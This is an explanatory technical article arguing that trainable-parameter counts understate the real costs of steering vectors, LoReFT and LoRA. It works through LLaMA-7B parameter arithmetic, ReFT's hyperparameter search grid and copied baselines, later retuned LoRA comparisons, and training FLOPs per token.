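# Costs hidden by trainable-parameter counts in steering and representation fine-tuning

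## What a trainable-parameter count includes and what it leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Training sets the values of its parameters, and even a small model has billions of them. To change how the finished model behaves, for example to make it more polite or better at school science questions, someone can resume training and change every parameter. This is called full fine-tuning, and it produces a new copy of the whole model for each behaviour. Some lighter methods train a small add-on to the parameters, while others leave the parameters alone and edit the numbers that flow through the model while it runs. Steering adds a fixed vector to those numbers, and representation fine-tuning (ReFT) edits them with small trained functions. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) argues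 that steering is a form of model adaptation and that researchers should compare it with fine-tuning and prompting on the same criteria.

Papers that compare steering and representation fine-tuning methods usually report a trainable-parameter count, which is the number of values that training adjusts and the finished method keeps, often given as a percentage of the base model's parameters. Steering vectors and ReFT have very low counts, sometimes zero, so people often call them efficient. The count measures exactly how much a user must store for each new behaviour, but it gives little information about the resources needed to find those values or to use them.

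### Layers, positions and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each input token into a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. It then applies a stack of layers in order, each of which takes the vectors for all the tokens and outputs a new vector for each one. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, written *h*, and the token's place in the sequence is its position. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the final position.

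The worked counts below use LLaMA-7B, an openly released model on which many of these methods report results. It has 6.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, and anyone editing hidden states has to choose which ones to change.

### Steering vectors, LoRA and LoReFT

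Steering replaces a hidden state *h* with

*h* + α*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, a single number that scales the push. (Papers also call it the factor or coefficient.) One simple recipe for *v* needs no training. In activation addition, a method from 2023, the user runs the model on two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", takes a hidden state from each at the same layer, and subtracts one from the other. The user then adds the difference, times a tuned constant, at every position of that layer when the model reads a new prompt. The vector has *d* = 4,096 values. Its trainable-parameter count is zero, because no training adjusted them, though the user still has to store the 4,096 values along with α and the number of the layer. A steering vector of the same size that somebody did train has a count of 4,096, about 0.00006% of LLaMA-7B.

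LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes weights instead of hidden states. A layer consists mostly of weight matrices, large grids of parameters that multiply the vectors passing through. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen matrix *W*₀ and train an addition to it:

*W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ turns vectors of length *d*_in into vectors of length *d*_out, then *A* has *r* rows and *d*_in columns, and *B* has *d*_out rows and *r* columns. The rank *r* is the number of dimensions in which the edit can act. LoRA stores *A* and *B*, a total of *r*(*d*_in + *d*_out) values for each matrix it edits. For a square matrix of width 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million entries, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts 262,144. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*₀, so the user can add it to *W*₀ once after training, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

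LoReFT is the main ReFT method, and the paper that introduced both, *ReFT* (2024), defines its edit as

*h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*)

Here *R* and *W* each have *r* rows and *d* columns, and *b* has *r* entries. *W* is a new trained matrix, separate from the model's own weights. The rows of *R* are perpendicular unit vectors that span a small subspace of the *d* dimensions. The edit computes the hidden state's *r* coordinates in that subspace (*Rh*), subtracts them from *r* target values (*Wh* + *b*), and uses *R*ᵀ to turn the difference into a vector of length *d*, which it adds to *h*. Since *RR*ᵀ is the identity, the new coordinates equal their targets, and the part of *h* outside the subspace doesn't change. The targets depend on *h*, so the vector added varies from token to token. If *W* equals *R*, the added vector is the same for every token, and the result is *h* + *R*ᵀ*b*, which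 is ordinary steering with the vector *R*ᵀ*b*.

### The counts for LLaMA-7B

A LoReFT edit stores *rd* values for *R*, *rd* for *W* and *r* for *b*, or 2*rd* + *r* in total. At rank 8 and width 4,096, that is 65,544 values. With one edit at each of 32 layers, shared by all the positions it modifies, the total is 2,097,408, or 0.031% of the model. *ReFT* lists this percentage for LoReFT on LLaMA-7B, using a setting that took a separate search to find.

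The same paper lists LoRA at 0.826%. That corresponds to a common set-up, which *DoTA* (2024) describes for LLaMA2-7B, a successor whose matrices have the same shapes: rank 32 on five matrices in every layer. Three of the five (query, key and value) belong to the attention mechanism and are 4,096 by 4,096. The other two, the up and down projections, connect the width of 4,096 to an inner width of 11,008. The sum per layer is

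3 × 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 2 × 32 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 1,753,088

and 32 layers make 56,098,816. A figure in *ChainDoRA* (2026) offers a check. It gives 56,975,360 parameters for DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains one extra value per output row of each matrix. Those extra values number 876,544 in this set-up, and subtracting them leaves 56,098,816 again.

| Method | Values stored | Setting | Count | Share of LLaMA-7B |
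|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | *d* | one layer | 4,096 | 0.00006% |
| LoReFT | 2*rd* + *r* per layer | rank 8, 32 layers, shared positions | 2,097,408 | 0.031% |
| LoRA | *r*(*d*_in + *d*_out) per matrix | rank 32, five matrices in each of 32 layers | 56,098,816 | 0.826% |

LoRA has about 27 times as many trainable parameters as LoReFT, which has 512 times as many as a single vector. These ratios depend on the settings as much as on the methods. For example, halving LoRA's rank would halve its count.

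Two different edits can also have the same parameter count. DiReFT, a simplified relative of LoReFT, does not require perpendicular rows and omits the subtraction, but its count follows the same formula, 2*rd* + *r*. In *ReFT*'s tuning experiments, the best DiReFT setting used rank 16 at only 8 layers, with separate parameters for positions at the start and end of the prompt. That comes to 131,088 × 8 × 2 = 2,097,408 parameters, the same total as for LoReFT. The paper recommends DiReFT as the faster of the two to train, but readers can't see that difference from the parameter percentage, which is 0.031% for both.

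### Where the count is the right measure

Each behaviour takes up storage, and for some users this is the main constraint. At two bytes per value, the vector in the table takes up 8 kilobytes, the LoReFT edit 4 megabytes and the LoRA matrices 112 megabytes, against roughly 13 gigabytes for another full copy of LLaMA-7B. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues calculated that one hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need about 35 terabytes, while one shared copy with one hundred sets of LoRA matrices would need 354 gigabytes. Small files also let an operator keep the base model in memory and swap behaviours while it is running. A company that serves a separate variant to each of a thousand customers has good reason to look at the parameter count first.

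### What the count omits

Six kinds of cost fall outside it.

- Somebody has to collect or write the examples from which a method learns, plus a development set, which is a further batch, separate from the test set, for choosing between versions.
- Somebody has to find a configuration that works, meaning one full choice of layer, token positions, rank, strength and training settings.
- When the output is free text, every candidate needs grading, by people or by an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person.
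- Training runs the whole base model on every example, however few values it updates, and has to hold that model in memory.
- Some methods depend on an upstream component that somebody trained earlier and that the count ignores.
- The edit may slow the model down or take up memory each time someone uses it.

A trial consists of building and scoring one configuration. A sweep is a search that tries every configuration on a list. The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of compute, that a researcher allows for choosing a configuration. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition.

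Training data is the clearest example of a resource that the trainable-parameter count doesn't measure. *ReFT* reports two LoReFT runs that taught Llama-2 7B to follow instructions, both with a count equal to 0.0039% of the model's parameters. One used a full dataset and the other used 1,000 examples, about a sixty-fourth of it. The smaller run did somewhat worse, with a win rate of 81.9% compared with 85.6%.

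Training takes less memory and time when the trainable-parameter count falls, but the savings are much smaller than the drop in the count. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues shrank the file of trained values about 10,000-fold, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Memory use during training fell only a little more than threefold, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Speed rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor, which cut the time per token by about a quarter. Training still had to keep the frozen model in memory and run it. A lower count can even add arithmetic. *ChainDoRA*, which compresses the LoRA matrices into chains of smaller blocks, warns that training FLOPs don't fall as much as the parameter count, because the blocks have to be multiplied back together during training.

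Upstream components matter most for steering. Ostermann and colleagues rate three ways of obtaining a steering vector on compute and, separately, on data. They give subtracting hidden states a plus on both. Optimising the vector by training gets a zero, their mark for mixed evidence. Taking it from a dictionary, a large catalogue of directions already extracted from the model, gets a minus on both. The ratings summarise a literature and are not direct measurements, so they are weak quantitative evidence. But all three methods can produce the same kind of object, a vector of 4,096 values.

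The extra computation needed to serve a model depends on where the edit acts. A model first processes the prompt, which is called prefill, and then generates the answer token by token, which is called decoding. During decoding, it reads the attention keys and values of earlier tokens from the KV cache instead of recomputing them. LoReFT edits a fixed number of prompt positions, so its extra work falls in prefill and doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The edits still influence the answer because the cache carries their effects forward. A steering vector that also acts on generated tokens adds a little work at every decoding step. Merged LoRA adds none, although it has by far the largest count in the table.

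None of this means that steering or ReFT takes a lot of resources. LoRA also needs data and a search, since its users have to pick a rank, a set of matrices and a learning rate, and full fine-tuning has its own settings. Leaving out a resource distorts a comparison only when the methods use different amounts of it. The one-time work of a search is also spread over all the behaviours or queries that benefit from it, so a long search for one vector may add almost nothing per query if the vector goes into a popular product. Whether the omitted effort is large or unequal has to be measured for each method.

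### The efficiency misnomer

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), published before ReFT, examined the cost indicators that machine-learning papers report, chiefly parameter counts, FLOPs and speed. Researchers often report only one or two because they assume that these indicators rise and fall together. The paper's central claim is that no single indicator is sufficient, because the ranking of two models can reverse under a different indicator.

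One of its examples concerns vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. The smaller the patches, the more tokens the model has to process. With patches 8 pixels wide, an image becomes a sequence of 785 tokens, and the model has 86.5 million parameters. With patches 64 pixels wide, the sequence has 17 tokens, and the model has 95.3 million parameters, because each larger patch needs a larger matrix to turn it into a vector. By parameter count the first model is the cheaper by 9%. But it needs 78.54 billion FLOPs per image where the second needs 0.93 billion, and 7.17 milliseconds where the second needs 0.11. On those two indicators it costs about 84 and 65 times as much. (The example is about cost alone. It doesn't show that the two models are equally accurate.)

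Dehghani and colleagues wrote about whole models, mostly for images, and their cases don't include steering. Applying the warning to steering and ReFT is therefore an inference, though it looks like a safe one. In the vision example, the indicators diverge because nearly the same parameters are used for very different amounts of computation. The gap can be wider with a steering vector, since the count leaves out the 6.7 billion frozen parameters used in almost all the arithmetic. The paper's remarks on parameter sharing are more relevant here. A model that reuses one set of weights at many depths has few parameters, but it performs as many operations as a model without sharing and must keep as many intermediate results in memory during training.

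The other indicators also have faults. FLOP counts don't reflect how much of the work a processor can do in parallel, and measured speed depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Comparing two models at equal compute can also be unfair if one has to be shrunk until it performs badly. Dehghani and colleagues recommend that authors report every indicator they can and limit their efficiency claims to the setup they measured. They consider the parameter count the most problematic indicator to use alone.

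## LoReFT: 0.031% of the parameters and the search behind the figure

The abstract of *ReFT* claims that its edits are 15 to 65 times more parameter-efficient than LoRA, and the paper's results tables show the small parameter counts next to scores that often beat LoRA's. LoReFT is a good first case for counting the omitted costs because the parameter savings are large and exact, and the paper lists the settings in its search space, though it doesn't report how much of that space was searched.

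### The results in 2024

The paper compares methods on four kinds of task. For the commonsense test, a model trains on a combined set of about 170,000 examples, then answers multiple-choice questions from eight datasets on subjects from everyday physics to school science. The arithmetic test uses four sets of word problems, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For instruction following, GPT-4 judges each answer against one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. The paper also uses eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding tasks, to test RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text rather than generating it.

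| Test | Base model | LoReFT | LoRA | LoRA's parameter count divided by LoReFT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | 27 |
| Commonsense | LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 80.5 | 27 |
| Commonsense | Llama-2 7B | 81.8 | 77.6 | 27 |
| Commonsense | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | 27 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | 27 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | 27 |
| Instruction following | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | 32 |
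| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 16 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | 16 |

The lower end of the claimed range matches the GLUE rows. The upper end matches an extra instruction-following run at half the rank. That run's trainable parameters equaled 0.0019% of the model's total, compared with 0.1245% for LoRA, and it still won 84.1% of its comparisons.

On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT's commonsense average is 5.5 points higher than LoRA's. About a third of that lead comes from HellaSwag, where the model picks the right ending for a passage (93.1 for LoReFT, 78.1 for LoRA). LoReFT leads DoRA, a LoRA variant, by only 1.3 to 2.1 points across base models when compared with the better of two DoRA versions for each model.

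LoReFT scores lower than LoRA on arithmetic. The gap is largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where LoReFT scores 26.0 on LLaMA-7B and LoRA scores 37.5. *ReFT* suggests that an edit to the prompt has less effect as the answer gets longer, and that the tasks are harder in general.

### Where the LoRA scores came from

All the LoRA scores in the table are copied from earlier papers. The commonsense scores come from the 2024 paper that introduced DoRA, and the arithmetic scores come from *LLM-Adapters*, a 2023 comparison of light fine-tuning methods. The instruction-following and GLUE scores come from the 2024 paper on RED, a method that rescales and shifts the hidden states at every position. *ReFT* has a stated policy of using tuned scores from earlier work where possible.

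Copying baselines is a common practice that saves compute and keeps results comparable across papers. But it also means that nobody set the tuning budgets for LoReFT and LoRA together, since LoReFT got a new search while LoRA kept whatever tuning its earlier users had done.

It is hard to establish how much tuning that was. According to *ALLoRA* (2024), the DoRA paper tried two learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters), 0.0001 and 0.0002, and reported the better result. That applies to DoRA itself, and the LoRA row may have been tuned more or less. Copied scores also stay in use for a long time. *BeamLoRA* (2025) lists LoRA at 77.6 on Llama-2 7B, and all eight task scores behind that average match those in *ReFT*. In the same table, DoRA loses its advantage on the larger Llama-2 13B, where it scores 83.2 and LoRA scores 83.7.

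### The search grid

Besides the layers, positions and rank, LoReFT users must choose whether the edits at the start and end of the prompt share parameters (tied) or have their own (untied). They must also choose the usual training settings. *ReFT* uses the following grid for LLaMA-7B, with GSM8K as the trial task.

| Setting | Values in the grid | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | first and last 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 tokens | 6 |
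| Sharing | tied or untied | 2 |
| Rank | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 4 |
| Layers | three different sets of eight, or all 32 | 4 |
| Dropout (share of values zeroed at random in training) | 0, 0.05 | 2 |
| Learning rate | seven values from 0.00009 to 0.003 | 7 |
| Weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero) | 0, 0.001, 0.002 | 3 |
| Batch size (examples per training step) | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 5 |
| Warm-up (share of training in which the learning rate rises) | 0, 0.06, 0.10 | 3 |
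| Epochs (passes through the training data) | 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 | 5 |

The first four rows describe the structure of the edit and allow 6 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 192 combinations. The six training settings allow 2 × 7 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 3,150, so the full grid has 192 × 3,150 = 604,800 configurations. The best LoReFT setting edits all 32 layers at rank 8 with tied parameters and trains for 12 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0009 with batches of 32.

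The paper does not report the number of trials, but it can't have been the full grid of 604,800. The researchers ran each experiment on a single GPU and report that a small training run on 1,000 examples took 18 minutes. At that speed, the full grid would have taken one GPU almost 21 years. Varying one setting at a time from a single starting configuration takes only 32 trials, and testing every structure once with fixed training settings takes 192.

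The authors seem to have tuned LoReFT in stages, judging by the advice in the paper's appendix. The appendix recommends starting with all layers and a low rank, tying as many parameters as possible, and leaving the learning rate, warm-up, dropout and weight decay until last, because these have much smaller effects. It also warns that ReFT can be sensitive to its settings, and the paper on LoFiT, a rival method, found the same.

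Each trial took much less compute than a final commonsense training run. The commonsense training set is more than 20 times the size of GSM8K's, so a 12-epoch trial on GSM8K processes less than a tenth as many examples as the 6-epoch commonsense run. LoReFT's commonsense results needed 12 final runs, three for each of four base models. By this rough estimate, which ignores example length and model size, 32 trials would have added about a quarter to the compute used for those runs, and 192 trials would have used more compute than all 12 runs combined.

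The LoReFT search on GSM8K was one of several. DiReFT, a simplified relative of LoReFT, had its own grid, which contains 1,411,200 configurations because it has seven values for weight decay. The instruction-following grid is much smaller, with 5,760 configurations, but for each trial the researchers generated answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo grade them. The GLUE grid has 1,382,400 configurations for each task and model size. The grids aren't exact records of what the researchers ran. For RTE, a small GLUE task on whether one sentence follows from another, the batch size chosen for DiReFT is 8, which isn't in the GLUE grid.

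*ReFT* argues that the positions are the only additional thing to consider compared with LoRA. The arithmetic roughly supports this, since the GSM8K grid would still have 50,400 configurations without the position and sharing rows. The grid's size is therefore a weak argument against LoReFT. The copied baselines are a stronger one, because the reader cannot tell from them whether LoRA had a comparable search.

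### Seven parameter counts for 192 structures

The 0.031% figure results from the search. On LLaMA-7B, a tied LoReFT edit of rank *r* at *L* layers has 8,193 × *r* × *L* parameters, and an untied one has twice as many. The number of edited positions doesn't affect the total, so the 192 structures have only seven different parameter counts, from 524,352 (0.008% of the model) to 33,558,528 (0.50%).

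Forty-two structures have the same parameter count, 2,097,408 (0.031%). Six edit all 32 layers at rank 8 with tied parameters, one for each choice of positions. Another 18 edit eight layers at rank 32 with tied parameters, and the last 18 edit eight layers at rank 16 with untied parameters. LoReFT's best setting is in the first group and DiReFT's is in the last. DiReFT's setting edits 22 prompt positions (the first 11 and last 11), but editing only two would give the same count.

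Even with the grid, it can be hard to tell which setting a percentage refers to. *ReFT* formally defines "untied" as giving each position its own edit. With DiReFT's 22 positions, that would take 23,071,488 parameters, or 0.34%. The reported 0.031% fits only if each layer has two edits, one for each end of the prompt. For instruction following, the setting marked as best has rank 4 at four layers with tied parameters. That makes 131,088 parameters, or 0.0019%, which matches the half-rank run. The headline run uses 0.0039%, so it must have had either a higher rank or untied edits.

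An ablation (an experiment that removes or changes parts of a method) shows how much the form of the edit matters at a given parameter count. On LLaMA-7B, four versions of the formula with 0.031% of the parameters have average arithmetic scores between 40.6 and 42.9. DiReFT scores lowest, although it is the only one besides LoReFT that had its own search. Replacing the LoReFT edit with a fixed steering vector, *h* + *R*ᵀ*b*, halves the parameter count and lowers the average from 42.6 to 31.3. The researchers ran that version with LoReFT's settings, so it might have done better with its own search.

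*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) helps to explain why the positions matter so much. According to its analysis, LoReFT and DiReFT make no geometric type of edit to a single hidden state that LoRA cannot. The analysis also finds that a LoReFT edit has *r*(2*d* + 1 − *r*) independent dimensions, slightly fewer than its stored values, because the rows of *R* must be perpendicular unit vectors. At rank 8 and width 4,096 that is 65,480 instead of 65,544, a trivial difference. LoReFT and DiReFT differ from LoRA in that they act only at chosen positions, which also prevents a user from merging them into the weights. The parameter count does not reflect this choice of positions, the most distinctive one in the design.

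### Choosing settings on 300 maths problems

For the commonsense and arithmetic tests, the researchers held out the last 300 examples of the GSM8K training set as a development set. They trained LLaMA-7B on the rest and kept the configuration that scored best on those 300 examples. They used the same configuration for LLaMA-13B without further tuning, and for the commonsense tasks with 6 epochs instead of 12.

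A development set of 300 problems gives a noisy ranking of configurations. At LoReFT's final GSM8K accuracy of 26%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so two configurations whose true accuracies differ by two or three points could easily be ranked in the wrong order. A longer search would mostly add more near-ties. The noise makes it less likely that the chosen configuration was the best in the grid, but it doesn't inflate the reported results, because the test problems are separate.

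The protocol also provides the best defence of the commonsense result. The search never used commonsense data, so it can't have fitted the settings to those eight tasks. LoReFT still beat LoRA on them, yet it lost on GSM8K, the dataset it was tuned on. If heavy tuning fully explained the lead, one would expect the opposite. However, the evidence is still consistent with an undertuned LoRA baseline.

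For instruction following, the researchers ran the search with LLaMA-7B on Alpaca-52K, a different instruction dataset, before training Llama-2 7B on the final data. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge during the search and GPT-4 for the reported scores, to avoid fitting the settings to one judge.

For GLUE, the LoReFT paper tuned each task separately for both sizes of RoBERTa. It used one random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a run) for the search, then averaged results over that seed and four new ones. For QQP, a task on duplicate questions, it ran RoBERTa-large three times per seed and kept the best run, because identical seeds gave different results. It replaced several seeds for RTE, where scores were unstable, following the RED paper. It also replaced one or two for CoLA, a task on whether sentences are grammatical.

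These exceptions matter for RoBERTa-large, where LoReFT averages 88.2 and LoRA 88.1. LoReFT leads by 2.5 points on CoLA and 1.2 on RTE, the two tasks with replaced seeds, but trails by about 0.6 points on average across the other six. The baseline scores for RTE also involved replaced seeds, so the replacements don't suggest unequal treatment on that task. Still, an overall lead of 0.1 is too small to be meaningful here. The paper's results section calls the GLUE scores comparable to other methods' scores, although its introduction and conclusion claim state-of-the-art performance on natural language understanding, the ability that GLUE tests.

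*ReFT* handles test data more carefully than much of the work it cites. It reports that a considerable part of the literature on light fine-tuning methods tunes directly on test sets, which inflates scores relative to real use. If this happened with any of the copied LoRA scores, it would have helped LoRA. *ReFT* also drops three arithmetic datasets because *LLM-Adapters* had accidentally let their test examples into the training data. It names the large search space as a limitation and gives automating the search as a goal. It also calls for future benchmarks to give each method the same compute or time for tuning, which its own comparison could not do because it used copied scores.

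### The rerun with matched epochs

The search had selected more training epochs for LoReFT than LoRA and DoRA had received, so LoReFT was retrained to check whether the extra epochs explained the results. The retraining used 3 epochs, like DoRA, and a batch size of 16 to match the number of training steps too.

| Average score | LoReFT, original run | LoReFT, 3 epochs | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 79.5 | 74.7 |
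| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 83.1 | 80.5 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 39.3 | 46.9 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 48.8 | 51.1 |

With fewer training epochs, LoReFT's commonsense lead on LLaMA-7B shrinks from 5.5 to 4.8 points, so the extra epochs account for only a small part of it. On arithmetic, cutting the original 12 epochs to 3 widens LoReFT's deficit on the 7B model from 4.3 to 7.6 points. Its scores fall by 3.2 to 6.7 points on three of the four sets of word problems and rise by 1 point on the fourth.

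This control is useful, and if anything it disadvantages LoReFT, which kept settings that the search had chosen for longer training. But it equalises only the final run. LoRA still had no search on the GSM8K development set, and nobody trained it for 6 epochs to see whether it would improve as well.

### LoRA after retuning

Two large studies from 2026 tuned the LoRA baseline properly. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) first checked how 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants chose their settings. Of these, 46 used a fixed learning rate for their results, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. The researchers then compared LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA, on four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, trying up to 16 learning rates for each method.

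The learning rate had a very large effect on scores. When Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, was trained on maths using LoRA and batches of 64, it scored 6.9% at a rate of 0.000011, 20.5% at 0.00063 and zero at 0.0063. Once each method had a suitable rate, the methods scored nearly the same. All ten were within 0.84 points of one another on Qwen3-0.6B, and the gaps stayed below 2 points on the larger models.

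He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached the same conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on 22 tasks. With proper settings, LoRA matched or beat most of the variants, and the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. The advice for ReFT, by contrast, is to tune the learning rate near the end of the search.

Neither comparison includes LoReFT, and Lee and colleagues leave the fine-tuning of hidden representations to future work. Their results are still relevant to the 2024 tables, which include DoRA. In the copied commonsense scores, DoRA is 3.4 points ahead of LoRA on LLaMA-7B and 4.4 ahead on Llama-3 8B. If tuning raises LoRA's scores enough to close most of that gap, as it did in the newer experiments, LoReFT's lead over a tuned LoRA would be closer to its lead over DoRA, which is about 1 to 2 points.

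That is an extrapolation, and some evidence counts against it. In the Gemma experiments with batches of 16, LoRA's best learning rate was 0.0002, one of the two values tried for DoRA. A short search can find a good value, so the copied LoRA scores may be closer to LoRA's best than the audit of 64 papers would suggest. Those experiments also used a different model, task and rank.

More recent scores on the commonsense tasks are consistent with LoRA having had room to improve, although they come from separate papers with separate tuning. *LoRA-DA* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 84.0 to 84.3 on Llama-2 7B for LoRA with improved starting values, trained on the same 170,000 examples. LoReFT scored 81.8 on that model in 2024. Papers on new variants still report gains over plain LoRA. For example, *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) reports an average of 85.15 on Gemma-7B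 for a new variant and 83.40 for LoRA, but this difference is no larger than those Lee and colleagues found between tuned methods.

LoReFT's advantage may be more secure at very low parameter counts. *LoFT* (2025) lists LoRA at rank 1 with an average of 66.6 on LLaMA-7B, far below LoReFT's 80.2. Rank 1 on the five matrices per layer counted earlier would mean 1,753,088 parameters, slightly fewer than LoReFT's total. The gap suggests that lowering LoRA's rank doesn't make it a substitute for LoReFT, though a learning rate chosen for a higher rank could explain part of the poor score.

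### ReFT on newer models

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the most direct later comparison in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They trained LoRA and ReFT at rank 8 on four newer models and six tasks, used a validation set to choose each learning rate from five values, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in points.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT |
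|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.1 | −2.8 |

In these runs, LoRA has about 10 to 13 times as many parameters as LoReFT and is ahead on every model. Three of the tasks (BoolQ, WinoGrande and the harder ARC set) are also in the 2024 commonsense test, where LoReFT led on all three with LLaMA-7B. In the new runs, LoRA wins on all three with all four models.

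There are reasons not to treat this as a final verdict on ReFT. Adila and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and they applied ReFT at every layer to match it. They say that ReFT's layers need to be chosen by empirical search, so fixing them removed a setting that ReFT users would normally tune. ReFT also remains in use as a reference method. For example, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls rank-4 LoReFT a competitive baseline on AxBench, a steering benchmark.

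The competing method is another example of how methods with equal parameter counts can perform differently. Like ReFT, it edits hidden states with a pair of low-rank matrices and trains the same percentage of parameters, but it doesn't use ReFT's perpendicular rows. Adila and colleagues report that it stays within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. On Gemma-3-1B, both methods train 0.04% of the parameters, but their scores differ by about 10 points.

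ReFT does better on instruction following, but with more parameters. Adila and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and measured how often its answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length. ReFT in its published configuration, rank 4 at four layers, won 9.5% of comparisons with 0.004% of the model's parameters. LoRA at rank 8 won 10.5% with 0.26%, 65 times as many parameters. Extending ReFT to all layers at rank 16 raised its win rate to 11.0%, about one standard error above LoRA's, but raised its parameter count to 0.05%, about a fifth of LoRA's.

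## Training compute and memory when only a vector is trained

Once someone has chosen a configuration, the final training run still uses compute and memory. The amount depends much less on how many values the run adjusts than on how much of the frozen model it has to run computations through to adjust them.

### FLOPs per token

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes some text and a loss function scores its predictions. In the backward pass, backpropagation computes gradients, working from the last layer towards the first. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a given number in the model changed slightly. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the trainable parameters.

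Almost all the arithmetic consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Suppose a matrix *W* turns a token's vector *x* into *y* = *Wx*, and let *g* be the gradient for *y*. Training *W* takes three products:

- *Wx*, the forward pass
- *W*ᵀ*g*, the gradient for *x*, which backpropagation passes on to the matrix below
- *gx*ᵀ, the gradient for *W* itself

Each product takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOPs per token for each of the three products, or 6*N* in total. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, uses the same estimate. The estimate leaves out the optimiser's arithmetic and attention's comparisons between tokens, which add more compute as the text gets longer.

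Freezing *W* removes only the third product. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) points out that a frozen matrix is still needed for the forward pass and for the gradient for its input. LoRA at every layer therefore takes about 4*N* FLOPs per token, plus 6 for each of its own parameters. For the 56-million-parameter LoRA on LLaMA-7B, the extra is only 0.05*N*. This LoRA trains less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but uses about two thirds as much compute per token.

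According to a formula in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026), passing the gradient back through a single frozen matrix of width 4,096 requires 16.8 million multiplications. LoRA's own matrices, at rank 32, require 524,288, about 3% as many.

Some published estimates omit the compute for backpropagating through frozen weights. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) estimates the backward pass at about twice the forward compute of the trained components. For LoRA, those components are only the small added matrices, so the total estimate is little more than 2*N* FLOPs per token, about half the actual compute.

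A lower cost per token also doesn't guarantee a much lower total. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen3-0.6B, training each until it could solve problems of the same length. LoRA took 1.56 times as many training steps at rank 8 and 1.13 times as many at rank 64. Its total compute was 0.95 and 0.85 times that of full fine-tuning. (These ratios come from one run per method, so they are approximate.)

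### One vector at layer 20 of 32

Now take LLaMA-7B with a single trainable vector at the output of layer 20. The forward pass goes through all 32 layers and costs 2*N*. The backward pass starts at layer 32 and can stop when it has the gradient for the output of layer 20, so it covers only 12 layers. The total is

2*N* + 2*N* × 12/32 = 2.75*N*

or about 18.4 billion FLOPs per token. Adding the vector and collecting its gradient takes roughly 8,000 of them. The 56-million-parameter LoRA has about 13,700 times as many trainable parameters, but the vector's compute per token is only about 31% lower.

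| What the user obtains for LLaMA-7B | Trainable parameters | Layers in the backward pass | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.7 billion | 32 | 6*N* |
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 56,098,816 | 32 | 4*N* |
| A trained vector at every layer | 131,072 | 31 | 3.94*N* |
| One trained vector at layer 10 | 4,096 | 22 | 3.38*N* |
| One trained vector at layer 20 | 4,096 | 12 | 2.75*N* |
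| A contrastive vector from layer 20 | 0 | none | 1.25*N* |

Training the vector takes less compute than training LoRA because of the vector's position. The same LoRA restricted to layers 21 to 32 would have 21 million trainable parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the vector, but its training compute would still be about 2.75*N* because its backward pass could stop at almost the same point. Training a vector at every layer takes nearly as much compute as training LoRA at every layer.

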